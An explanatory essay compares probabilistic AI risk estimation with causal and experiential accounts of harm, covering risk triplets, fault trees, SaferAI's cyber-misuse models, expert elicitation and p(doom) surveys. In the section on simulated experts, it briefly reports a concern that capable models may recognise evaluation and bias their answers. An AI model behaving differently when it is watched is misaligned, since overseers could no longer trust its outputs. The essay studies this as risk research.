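# Probabilistic risk estimation versus causal and experiential accounts of harm from AI

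## What it means to estimate, explain or describe a harm

Artificial intelligence systems now help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment, and their mistakes sometimes harm people. Researchers study these harms in several ways. Some estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, often with probabilistic risk assessment, a method from nuclear engineering that breaks a possible accident into steps and gives each a probability. Others give causal accounts, which explain step by step how a harm happened or could happen. Others collect experiential accounts, in which the people affected describe what they lived through. Critics have accused researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI, of favouring estimates.

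An invented case shows how estimating, explaining and describing a harm differ. A city benefits office uses an AI system to score claims for signs of fraud. The system flags a hospital cleaner who is paid every four weeks, because two of her paydays fall in the same calendar month and it counts the second payment as income from an undeclared job. Under its rules, the office freezes payments on any high score. The caseworker who should check the flag has ninety other flags to check that day, and the letter asking the cleaner for an explanation goes out three weeks late. Her payments stop for eleven weeks before a clerk spots the mistake and the office pays her everything it owes.

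Estimating a harm means working out how often it happens. Suppose an office uses an AI system to check 40,000 claims a year, and the system flags 800 of them, 200 wrongly. An auditor can report that the system wrongly flags one claim in 200, or that one flag in four is wrong. Both figures are correct, because the first is a share of all claims and the second is a share of flagged claims. A manager could use either to decide whether to keep the system or how many reviewers to hire.

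Neither figure would help anyone repair it. To do that, the manager has to trace how the paydays, the automatic freeze and the overworked caseworker led to the error. Changing any one of these might have prevented the harm to the cleaner.

The office's files show an error, a correction and a full repayment, but almost nothing about how the eleven weeks affected the cleaner. If someone asked her, she might say that she borrowed from her sister, that the word "fraud" in the letter frightened her more than the missing money did, and that she no longer claims a child supplement she is entitled to. The office needs to hear this to work out what it owes her beyond the arrears. Anyone who plans to count the harm needs to hear it too, because the form doesn't cover unclaimed supplements.

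### Hazard, risk and the set of triplets

Safety engineers have fixed terms for the parts of such a story. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". In the benefits office, the hazard is software that misreads pay dates, connected to a rule that freezes payments. A harm, in the broad sense, is an actual or possible setback to a person, group or institution. The harm pathway is the sequence of events and conditions that leads from the hazard to the harm. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of the harm. The guide divides likelihood into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the cleaner, these were the month with two paydays, the flag, and the review that should have caught the mistake.

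Lawmakers have adopted the engineers' formula. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which sets rules for AI systems sold or used in the EU, defines risk as "the probability of an occurrence of harm" combined with the severity of that harm (European Commission, *Article 3*).

The best-known attempt to make this exact is older. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, began by separating risk from hazard. The ocean is a hazard, they wrote; crossing it in a rowboat carries great risk and crossing it in the liner Queen Elizabeth very little. They then proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each possible course of events gets one line in a list, with a scenario *s*, a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*. The risk is the whole list, a set of triplets:

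R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

For the invented office, the list of what can follow a wrong flag might look like this, in order of rising severity.

| Scenario | Claimants per 40,000 | Probability | Probability of this or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer clears the flag before any payment is missed | 120 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Payments stop for up to four weeks | 60 | 0.0015 | 0.002 |
| Payments stop for longer and rent goes unpaid | 18 | 0.00045 | 0.0005 |
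| The claimant loses her home | 2 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

The last column adds up the probabilities from the bottom row upward. Kaplan and Garrick call the plot of these sums against severity a risk curve. They objected to the common shorthand of risk as probability times consequence, because multiplication makes a rare disaster equal to a frequent nuisance. For example, an error that costs 1,000 claimants one week's money each and an error that costs 20 claimants fifty weeks' money each both add up to 1,000 weeks of lost money, but few people would call them the same risk.

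The scenario, then, is already part of the estimate. To fill in the probability column, someone must first say what might happen, which takes at least a rough causal account. To fill in the damage column, they need some idea of what the event does to people. In a footnote, Kaplan and Garrick define a hazard as the same list without the probabilities. Estimating, explaining and describing a harm therefore overlap, but they still differ in emphasis and method. A scenario in a risk list is a category, such as "pipe break" in a reactor study, which covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, whereas an investigator wants to know why a particular pipe broke. And an entry such as "eleven weeks" in the damage column can hardly convey the cleaner's fear of the next letter.

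The list may also omit a dangerous scenario because nobody has thought of it, a weakness that critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents, had already pointed out. Kaplan and Garrick replied that the same gap affects every alternative, including not building reactors. They also suggested adding a line for "other" scenarios and estimating its frequency from the fact that none has yet occurred. That works better for old technologies than for new ones. If an event occurs at random at a steady rate, ten years without it rules out only rates higher than about one every three years, at the usual 95% level, and one year without it rules out very little. The absence of such events also doesn't show how bad one would be.

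### Two readings of probability

The 0.005 in the table is a frequency that comes from counting 200 wrong flags among 40,000 claims. Other probabilities are not based on counts. An official might estimate a 10% chance that the whole system will fail on the day a new benefit launches. There is only one launch, so the 10% expresses how confident the official is that the system will fail. Philosophers call this a degree of belief. One traditional way to define it is through betting. The official's degree of belief is 10% if she would willingly buy or sell, for 10 cents, a bet that pays a dollar if the system fails.

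Kaplan and Garrick accepted both readings but named them separately, using "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge. They used frequency to calibrate probability. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence you would have in drawing a number no higher than 632 from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, and you can then use the same scale for a horse race. Aven (2010) explains how the two can be used together. When situations repeat, the probabilities in the triplets are frequencies that nobody knows exactly, and degrees of belief express the uncertainty about them. For example, an auditor who has checked only a sample of flags might be 90% sure that the true error rate is below one claimant in 150.

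Counting also requires judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of its author's chance of living to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor, and the survival rate differs between those groups, so the frequencies alone do not determine which rate is his. The same problem arises for the cleaner. The system wrongly flags one in 200 of all claimants. But suppose that 3,000 of the 40,000 claimants, including her, are paid every four weeks, and that 150 of the 200 wrong flags fall on them. Her chance was then one in 20. Both rates are correct, and the choice between them depends on which facts about her seem relevant, which is partly a question about causes.

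### General and singular causation

The claim "systems like this cause wrongful stoppages" needs different evidence from the claim "this system stopped her payments". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) illustrates the difference with two sentences. Philosophers call "The drought caused the famine" a claim of singular causation because it is about one drought and one famine. "Drowsy driving causes crashes" is a claim of general causation because it is about drowsy driving in general.

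Courts meet this distinction when someone blames an illness on a chemical. In *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) told judges that epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, concentrates on whether an agent can cause a disease and leaves open whether it did so in a particular person. The same distinction applies to the benefits office. Suppose that its clerks wrongly stopped 300 claims a year before the software arrived, and that the software and its reviewers now wrongly stop 80. The software does well on the general question because it has lowered the rate of the harm, but it still stopped the cleaner's payments, and the lower rate does not answer her complaint.

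Something can cause a harm even if another cause would have produced the same harm without it. In such cases, asking whether the harm would have happened anyway fails as a test for singular causation. It is still a natural test, and some computer scientists have built a formal definition of harm on that comparison. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a terminally ill patient dies of an accidental overdose of morphine. Nearly everyone agrees that the morphine killed her, even though the disease would have done so otherwise. Likewise, the software would be the cause of the freeze on the cleaner's claim even if a clerk had already picked the claim for a spot check that would have frozen it the next day.

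Evidence about populations and evidence about mechanisms support each other. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) describes how knowing the way a toxic substance acts on the body helps to show whether a statistical association is causal, and how data on people help to show whether a result from animals carries over to humans. Similarly, a rise in wrongful stoppages after an office installs new software suggests that the software is the cause, and this becomes much more convincing once a programmer finds the payday error.

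### Measuring a harm and understanding it

Some of the disagreement over methods comes from an older one in the social sciences. Positivist researchers treat social life as something they can observe from outside and measure. They look for patterns that hold across many cases and trust a measurement more if others can repeat it and get the same result. Interpretivist researchers start from the fact that people act on what events mean to them, so an outsider who records only the events will miss part of what happened. A positivist might ask 500 claimants to rate their distress from 0 to 10. An interpretivist might spend an afternoon with each of twenty and learn that for many of them the accusation was worse than the lost money, which the survey had no question about. Researchers could then use the survey to find out how common that feeling is, which they could not do from the interviews.

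The divide between these approaches only partly matches the divide between numbers and words. A positivist can sort interviews into categories and count them, and Kaplan and Garrick, whose treatment of risk is mathematical, held that risk depends on the observer. They mention a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching in was no risk, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Kaplan and Garrick attribute this difference only to what each person knows, so two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same risk.

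Writing as a safety engineer, Habli (2024) argues in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* that risk is a "social construct" rather than an objective truth to be calculated. Uncertainties that are hard to quantify, such as how people will actually use a tool, shape it. He also asks to whom a risk is unacceptable, and wants the people affected to help answer that question. Kaplan and Garrick had treated acceptability as a choice of the option with the best mix of cost, benefit and risk. Their approach seems sound, but it leaves someone to decide what goes into that mix. The cleaner and the office manager, for example, could agree on every fact in the file and still disagree about how bad those eleven weeks were.

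### Which setbacks count as harm

For decades system safety, the engineering discipline that supplied most of these definitions, mainly counted damage to bodies and things as harm. The entry *harm* (2013) in Electropedia, an online technical vocabulary, keeps the 1999 wording, which begins with "physical injury" and goes on to health, property and the environment. ISO/IEC had dropped the word "physical" by the 2014 edition. Even under the newer wording, it is doubtful that the cleaner was harmed unless her health suffered.

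Safety engineers had good reasons to count only physical damage as harm. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, point out that physical damage is comparatively easy to observe and measure, and that nearly everyone agrees it is bad. The systems of the 1950s to the 1980s could also do little other harm, since they followed fixed rules and stayed within one industry. AI systems that talk with their users can harm them psychologically, and Fearnley and colleagues want safety engineers to count this harm too. They set a low threshold, emotional or mental suffering or distress, because they think a stricter test such as a psychiatric diagnosis would not reflect what users go through. A low threshold for harm need not make every system unsafe, because engineers would still ask whether the risk is acceptable. Counting psychological harm also has a legal precedent in Britain's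 Online Safety Act of 2023, which defines harm as physical or psychological.

Fearnley and colleagues exclude systemic harms, meaning damage to whole communities or institutions, such as entrenched discrimination or weakened democracy. These harms develop slowly and depend on politics and culture as much as on the software, and testers cannot find them by inspecting a model's outputs. Fearnley and colleagues also worry that a discipline responsible for every social ill would no longer have a clear scope. They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine the American workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers.

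Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the opposite view in *What Is AI Safety?*. They count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, including bias, privacy and economic harms as well as catastrophes. Their reasons are largely practical. The boundaries of a field affect who gets funding and whom governments consult as experts, so a narrow definition sidelines some harms before anyone has compared their importance.

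The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Fearnley and colleagues show that existing engineering methods handle systemic harm badly. This is a reason to give the work to people with other methods, not a reason to think the harm less serious. They accept this, and would classify the work as "ethical AI". Harding and Kirk-Giannini would answer that the label matters when work called "safety" gets more money and influence. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) takes no side on whether the wider meaning of "safety" is progress, but it adds that human extinction is as new to the concept as social injustice is, compared with traditional safety engineering. Researchers who focus on catastrophe therefore cannot appeal to the engineering tradition to exclude injustice.

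The preamble to the European Union's AI Act lists physical, psychological, societal and economic harm, but the Act's definition of a "serious incident" is narrower. According to the European Commission, it covers death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. The cleaner's distress would qualify only if it seriously damaged her health or if the office had breached one of those duties.

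The estimated risk depends on which definition of harm is used. If only bodily injury counts, most lines in the office's table have a damage of zero, and the risk stays close to zero however often the system errs. If distress counts, all 80 claimants who missed payments may belong in the total, and perhaps some of the other 120 as well. Measuring systemic harm would require a different table, broken down by group. Three-quarters of the wrong flags fell on people paid every four weeks, who make up 7.5% of claimants, a pattern the cleaner had no way of knowing about.

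## Models that put a number on AI risk

Unlike the benefits office's wrong flags, accidents that have not happened yet cannot be counted. Nuclear engineers met this problem in the early 1970s, when large reactors were too new to estimate a meltdown rate from experience. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, they combined the rates of the smaller failures that make up an accident, many of which happen often enough to count. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 specialists, describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees.

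A fault tree is a diagram that works backwards from a failure to its causes. Suppose a power plant has two emergency generators, and an engineer wants to know how often both would be out of action. Each fails to start one time in 20, so both fail by chance one time in 400, or 0.0025. They also share a fuel tank, and bad fuel would stop both. If that happens one time in 1,000, the total is about 0.0035. An AND gate joins the two separate breakdowns, because without bad fuel both must happen to put both generators out of action. An OR gate joins that pair to the bad fuel, because either would be enough. An engineer who overlooked the shared tank would underestimate the probability by nearly 30%.

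An event tree runs forwards from a first mishap and branches wherever a safety system or an operator can succeed or fail. Suppose the same plant loses outside electricity once in ten years, its generators then fail with probability 0.0035, and the crew fails to restore power in time with probability 0.2. Multiplying the three gives 0.00007 a year, or one damaged reactor core in about 14,000 years. Nobody could have observed such a rate directly. Regulators have since written such figures into law. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

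Generators suit this treatment because manufacturers can test thousands of them and each does one job. An AI model has no such parts, because its behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings that training adjusts together, and nobody can give any one of them a failure rate. People can also use it in ways its developers never thought of. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares the task to assessing a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while running. Some modellers therefore break down what people do with the system instead of the system itself. A criminal who uses AI still has to choose a victim, gain access and get paid. Criminals did all of this before AI, so modellers have records to start from.

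### SaferAI's six steps

The fullest method of this kind comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) begin by criticising the safety policies of AI companies. Most of these policies set limits on what a model can do and promise precautions once a model reaches them. But a capability is only a hazard, so a company that knows its model has passed a limit still doesn't know how likely harm is, how bad it would be, or how much the precautions reduce it.

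The modellers begin by choosing scenarios. In cybercrime, where they have tested the method most, a scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. Their lists gave 560 combinations. They threw out implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military sites, and favoured those that were common in the past or where AI seemed likely to help most.

Next they break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. They then split the chance of success into stages, and how finely to split it is a matter of judgement. Small stages are easier to estimate and easier to match with a test of what AI can do. But an expert who estimates overall success draws on an intuitive sense of every route an attacker might take, and any written list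 of stages leaves some routes out. Experts may also picture different routes when they estimate the separate stages, so that their combined estimates don't describe any attack that could happen.

The third step is to set a baseline, the risk if attackers didn't use AI. The team takes this from crime statistics, case studies and incident reports, and asks a specialist to review it. To test such reviews, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one security expert, along with the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three, so he was evidently reading critically, but he was only one reviewer, and his silence about the other nine doesn't prove them right.

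For the fourth step, the team uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, as an indicator of how capable an AI model is. Controlled trials can directly measure how much a model helps people, but they are expensive and go out of date with each new model. Anyone can run a benchmark cheaply on each new model.

### Asking experts for the missing numbers

No formula connects a benchmark score to the amount of crime, so the fifth step relies on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' numerical judgements. The team ranks the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picks about five of them. For each task, it asks experts how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI model would be to get through a given stage of the attack if that task were the hardest the model could reliably solve (more than nine times in ten). The answers give a curve relating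 benchmark score to probability of success. The rise above the baseline is the uplift, the amount by which AI improves the attackers' chances. These experts estimate one stage at a time, whereas forecasters who put a probability on human extinction from AI often give a single figure for the whole sequence of events.

The questioning follows a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, compare their reasoning and then answer again. SaferAI's version is called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. Suppose three experts put the chance of success at one stage at 0.10, 0.15 and 0.40. In the discussion, the third explains that she was imagining a target with no security staff. She changes her answer to 0.20, and the average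 falls from 0.22 to 0.15. If the three had talked before writing anything down, the other two might have raised their estimates to be closer to hers.

A single risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work, and few people know both AI and the crime in question. The team has therefore also tried simulating experts. It gives a language model the profiles of five security specialists with different backgrounds, asks it to answer as each of them, and averages the results. This is much faster, but it raises a problem of circularity that came up at the 2026 workshop. The estimator is the same kind of system as the one it assesses, so the two may share blind spots. Jackson and colleagues add that more capable models may recognise when they are being evaluated, which could bias their answers.

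### Combining the estimates

Here is an invented example of the final step, with criminal groups that extort money from small firms.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active groups | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 6 | × 1.2 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.10 | 0.18 | × 1.8 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | × 1.1 |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | about $28.5 million | × 2.85 |

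The total has nearly tripled, although no single factor has doubled. A company that tested only whether its model makes attacks more likely to succeed would have found the 1.8-fold increase and missed the rest of the added risk.

The 0.18 chance of success with AI is only an estimate. If the experts' range is 0.12 to 0.30, that factor alone could put the total anywhere from $19 million to $47.5 million, and the other three factors have ranges too. Multiplying all the lowest values together and then all the highest would be misleading, because the factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme at once. Monte Carlo simulation avoids this problem. A computer picks a value for each factor at random from the experts' ranges, multiplies them, records the total, and repeats this many times. From the resulting spread of totals, the modellers can report, say, a 10% chance that damage will exceed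 $45 million. In SaferAI's version, each run takes all its values from the same expert, so that the simulation does not mix assumptions that no single person holds.

Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's stages is valid only if the stages are independent. An attack with three independent stages, each with a 0.5 chance of success, succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. But if every stage depends entirely on whether the AI model is good at this kind of work, the stages succeed or fail together, and the probability is 0.5, four times as high. When an attacker has alternative routes, wrongly assuming independence overstates the risk instead. Two independent routes, each with a 0.5 chance, give the attacker a 0.75 chance of getting in, but if the routes succeed or fail together, the chance is only 0.5.

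SaferAI partly avoids this by asking for the chance of each stage given that the earlier ones succeeded. In the extreme case, an expert should answer 0.5, 1 and 1, and multiplying these gives the correct 0.5. The method works only if experts keep the condition in mind through dozens of questions. It also ignores some other links. For example, more criminals will probably join in if attacks become more likely to succeed, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge they do not model. According to the workshop paper, most current models assume independence, and this assumption is rarely justified. Capabilities tend to rise together, and the number of possible links grows quickly, from 10 pairs among five factors to 45 among ten.

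Two further simplifications probably make the totals too low. Experts estimate the average damage per attack, and the simulation accounts for their uncertainty about that average but not for how damage varies between attacks. One $100 million disaster in every thousand attacks would add only $100,000 to the average, but a firm or an insurer would want to know about that disaster as well as the average. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately. For simplicity, SaferAI also sets the "leak term", an allowance for routes to harm that nobody has listed, to zero. This term has the same purpose as the line for "other" scenarios that Kaplan and Garrick wanted in every risk list.

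### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Their indicators were Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. Nine security experts took part in a Delphi exercise on only one of the nine scenarios. To produce estimates on a larger scale, the team used simulated experts, and one human expert checked the simulated experts' uplift figures for implausible values.

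In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time than with no AI. It rose considerably further when the team assumed that AI could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. AI did not consistently favour either skilled or unskilled attackers. All four factors contributed to the increase, so the team found no single point at which to block it.

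The "best systems of the time" were those of 2025, and AI has advanced a long way since. The estimates for fully solved benchmarks may therefore now be more accurate than the ones for "current" systems. A solved benchmark is also no longer a useful indicator, because every strong model gets nearly full marks. SaferAI's rules exclude such benchmarks, so the modellers must keep finding harder ones and asking the experts again.

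The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but they often predicted much less uplift in quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. Their estimates of total risk were also lower. The gap widened as the benchmark tasks got harder. Because the figures are multiplied together, an estimator whose numbers for attackers, attempts and damage are each half of someone else's gets a total one-eighth as large. The simulated experts were also more certain of their answers.

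Nobody knows whether the human or the simulated experts were closer to the truth. The human experts disagreed widely about quantities, which, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit to constrain the estimates. If the humans were right, the scenarios that depend on simulated experts understate the uplift. SaferAI found that its simulated experts gave similar answers with either of the two benchmarks, within 3.6 percentage points, but this consistency does not show that the answers were accurate.

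Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They publish them anyway so that critics can dispute a particular figure, such as the number of attempts per group. When two people both describe a risk only as "significant", they may disagree about its size without noticing.

### Bands instead of exact figures

Wisakanto and colleagues accept less precision to cover more kinds of harm. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. SaferAI models a few selected scenarios closely, while assessors using Wisakanto and colleagues' method work through a long checklist of what an AI system can do, what it knows, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could affect. For each entry, they look for both harm the system could cause by doing something well, such as planning a fraud,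 and harm it could cause by doing something badly, such as misjudging a medical case.

The assessors then assign each scenario to one of nine likelihood bands and one of six severity levels. In most of the likelihood bands, the upper limit is ten times the lower. The lowest severity level starts at one death or $10 million in damage, and the highest at 500 million deaths. To find the likelihood, assessors multiply the chance that the AI has a capability, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that harm follows. With invented values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.04, the result is 0.002, or one in 500, which falls in the band from one in 1,000 to one in 100. A colleague who thought the last value should be 0.1 would get one in 200 and choose the same band, so the two would not need to resolve their disagreement.

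Bands also hide real changes. The hypothetical extortion groups did $10 million of damage a year without AI and $28.5 million with it. Both amounts fall in the lowest severity band and are almost certain to occur in any year, so both get a risk level of 4 out of 9. An assessor who looked only at the risk level would conclude that AI had made no difference. The benefits office from the previous section would fall below the scale, since 80 wrongful stoppages cause no deaths and far less than $10 million in damage.

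The final risk level combines likelihood and severity in one number, so it is open to Kaplan and Garrick's objection to treating a rare disaster as equal to a frequent smaller one. An event that would kill at least 500 million people, with odds between one in ten million and one in a million, gets a 6. So does an event that would kill at least 700 people, with odds between one in 100 and one in ten. Assessors also receive a grid showing the number of scenarios at each combination of likelihood and severity, which distinguishes the two cases.

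If assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the framework keeps the highest estimate, and it does the same when several scenarios fall under one heading. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this rule to avoid underestimating risk, but it gives ten separate dangers at level 6 the same score as one. A longer search can also raise the score but never lower it, so a system may score worse just because its assessors were more diligent. SaferAI instead averages estimates, which can understate the risk when only one of several experts has spotted a real danger.

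### Bayesian networks and the point at which to stop

A regulator with an estimate still has to decide how much risk is too much. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, examined the limits that AI companies had set for themselves and found most of them too vague to enforce, because they depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". The start-up Magic was one of the few exceptions. It set one of its limits at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI once proposed a limit based on doubling an operator's productivity, but later dropped it.

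Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network as an alternative. This is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact and each arrow shows that one fact affects the chances of another. They illustrate it with phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. A made-up network with two nodes shows how it works. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that criminals have widely adopted AI for writing such messages. If they have, the chance that the volume of messages doubles within a year is 0.6, and if they haven't, it is 0.1. The overall chance of a doubling is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25.

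Analysts can also use the network to reason from an effect back to its cause. If the volume does double, the probability that criminals have adopted AI rises from 0.3 to 0.72, because the case in which they had adopted it accounted for 0.18 of the 0.25 chance of doubling (0.18 ÷ 0.25 = 0.72). In a large network, one new test result or crime report changes every connected probability in this way, including the probability of having crossed the limit. Analysts can then change one node at a time to see which development would push the risk over the limit soonest.

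This inference depends on the 0.1 used for the chance of a doubling without AI. If the true value were 0.4, the same evidence would raise the probability of widespread AI use only to 0.39. Real data do not settle that value. An industry group counted about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025, but the counts alone do not show how much of the increase came from AI and how much from other changes over those five years. Jackson and colleagues also point out that security firms have a commercial reason to play up the threats they sell protection against.

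Large networks soon become unmanageable. A node that depends on five others, each with four possible states, needs 1,024 sets of probabilities, and experts would have to supply most of them. The arrows also cannot form a loop, even though some influences run both ways, as when criminals adapt to spam filters and the filters' makers adapt to the criminals. SaferAI also uses a Bayesian network to combine its stages, so the two proposals differ more in purpose than in mathematics. SaferAI uses its network to add up the damage from particular attacks, while Jackson and colleagues use theirs to monitor how close the overall situation has come to a limit. The network cannot supply that limit, which they regard as a decision for society.

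### Nothing to test the models against

Modellers of catastrophic AI risk cannot check their models against past events, as an insurer can check a flood model against past floods, because the catastrophes have not happened and few people have documented the near misses. Jackson and colleagues admit in the workshop paper that they cannot show a model is accurate without outcomes to compare it with, and that the purpose of the model is to prevent those outcomes.

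Estimates for common crimes are easier to check. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly totals stay flat, SaferAI's team accepts that something in the model must be wrong. Even this test is rough, because sources differ widely in their estimates of the damage and incident reports rarely record whether the attacker used AI. The test will also get harder as AI becomes part of ordinary crime, because fewer attacks will happen without it and the baseline will rest on older and older data.

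The workshop participants identified two other weaknesses. A set of scenarios covers only part of what could go wrong, so the total is probably a lower bound. That may be good enough for comparing two defences, but a regulator who wants assurance that damage will stay below some limit needs an upper bound. Most models are also static, describing one attack against one set of defences, while attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month. Modellers could add these reactions, but they would have to guess many more numbers. Or they could keep the models simple and rebuild them often, which takes money and people that the field lacks.

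*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares five other industries (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) and finds that all of them combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. Engineers can often derive such a guarantee from a machine's design, but developers of today's AI models mostly can't, because the models' behaviour comes from training and nobody fully understands it. If regulators adopted risk models for AI now, they would have to rely on the estimates more than any of those industries does, with less evidence to support them.

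Modellers can partly check their estimates by varying each input to see whether the conclusion holds, or by running a controlled trial of a single stage and comparing the result with the experts' predictions. They can also build several models and look for agreement, as climate scientists do, although agreement means less if all the models use the same experts and benchmarks. A model can rank defences correctly even when its totals are badly wrong. In the extortion example, a defence that cut the chance of success from 0.18 to 0.12 would reduce expected damage to $19 million, and one that cut attempts from six to five would reduce it to $23.8 million. If each attack actually did ten times as much damage, both totals would be far too low, but the first defence would still be better.

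Modellers have another reply. Murray and colleagues argue that building the causal structure is valuable even before anyone adds a probability. The structure brings test results, trials and incident reports into one account of how harm comes about. It can also reveal combinations of capabilities that are dangerous only together, and stages at which a single precaution would block many attacks. This seems right, but it justifies drawing the diagram, not adding numbers to it. Some safety engineers deliberately stop at the diagram and analyse hazards without probabilities.

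The engineer finds the generators' shared fuel tank by drawing the fault tree, without knowing any failure rates. She needs the rates to choose between buying a third generator and giving each of the existing two its own tank. With the rates above, a third generator would cut the chance of losing all emergency power from 0.0035 to about 0.0011, while separate tanks would cut it only to about 0.0026. She can take her rates from test records, but the AI modellers have to get most of theirs by asking experts.

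## Expert forecasts and written scenarios of AI catastrophe

Many estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe come from surveys and forecasting contests rather than from a risk model. Participants read a description of an outcome, usually with a deadline, and each gives one probability meant to cover every way it could happen. People in AI safety call that number p(doom), for "probability of doom".

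In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers how likely it was that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is about three times the median because some researchers gave very high answers. The organisers of a Harvard event asked their audience nearly the same question beforehand, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who choose to attend a talk on human extinction are presumably more worried about it than most.

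The method of combining answers affects the estimate too. Samotsvety (2024), a team with a strong record in forecasting contests, estimated the chances of several possible precursors of existential catastrophe. For AI, six members answered 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The mean is 17.3% and the median 13%, but the team published 9.7%. That figure comes from converting each answer to odds, multiplying the six together, taking the sixth root and converting the result back to a probability. This method gives very low answers more influence than an ordinary average does.

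The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a survey of college graduates whose median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Experts who had already thought about the question would probably shift less, but nobody knows how much less.

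### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The most elaborate attempt to improve these forecasts was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, or "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, in which participants forecast alone, argued in separate teams of specialists and superforecasters, argued in mixed teams, and then read another team's arguments. Because FRI could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, it paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

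The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts answered 0.25% or less, and another quarter answered 12% or more.

After four months of argument, "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this hard to explain if participants were carefully weighing evidence about the distant future. They think participants more likely looked for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where being wrong would never embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run,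 and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

There are more ordinary explanations as well. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and some participants complained that comment threads were a poor way to resolve disagreements. The two groups also differed from the start. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that treats preventing human extinction as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

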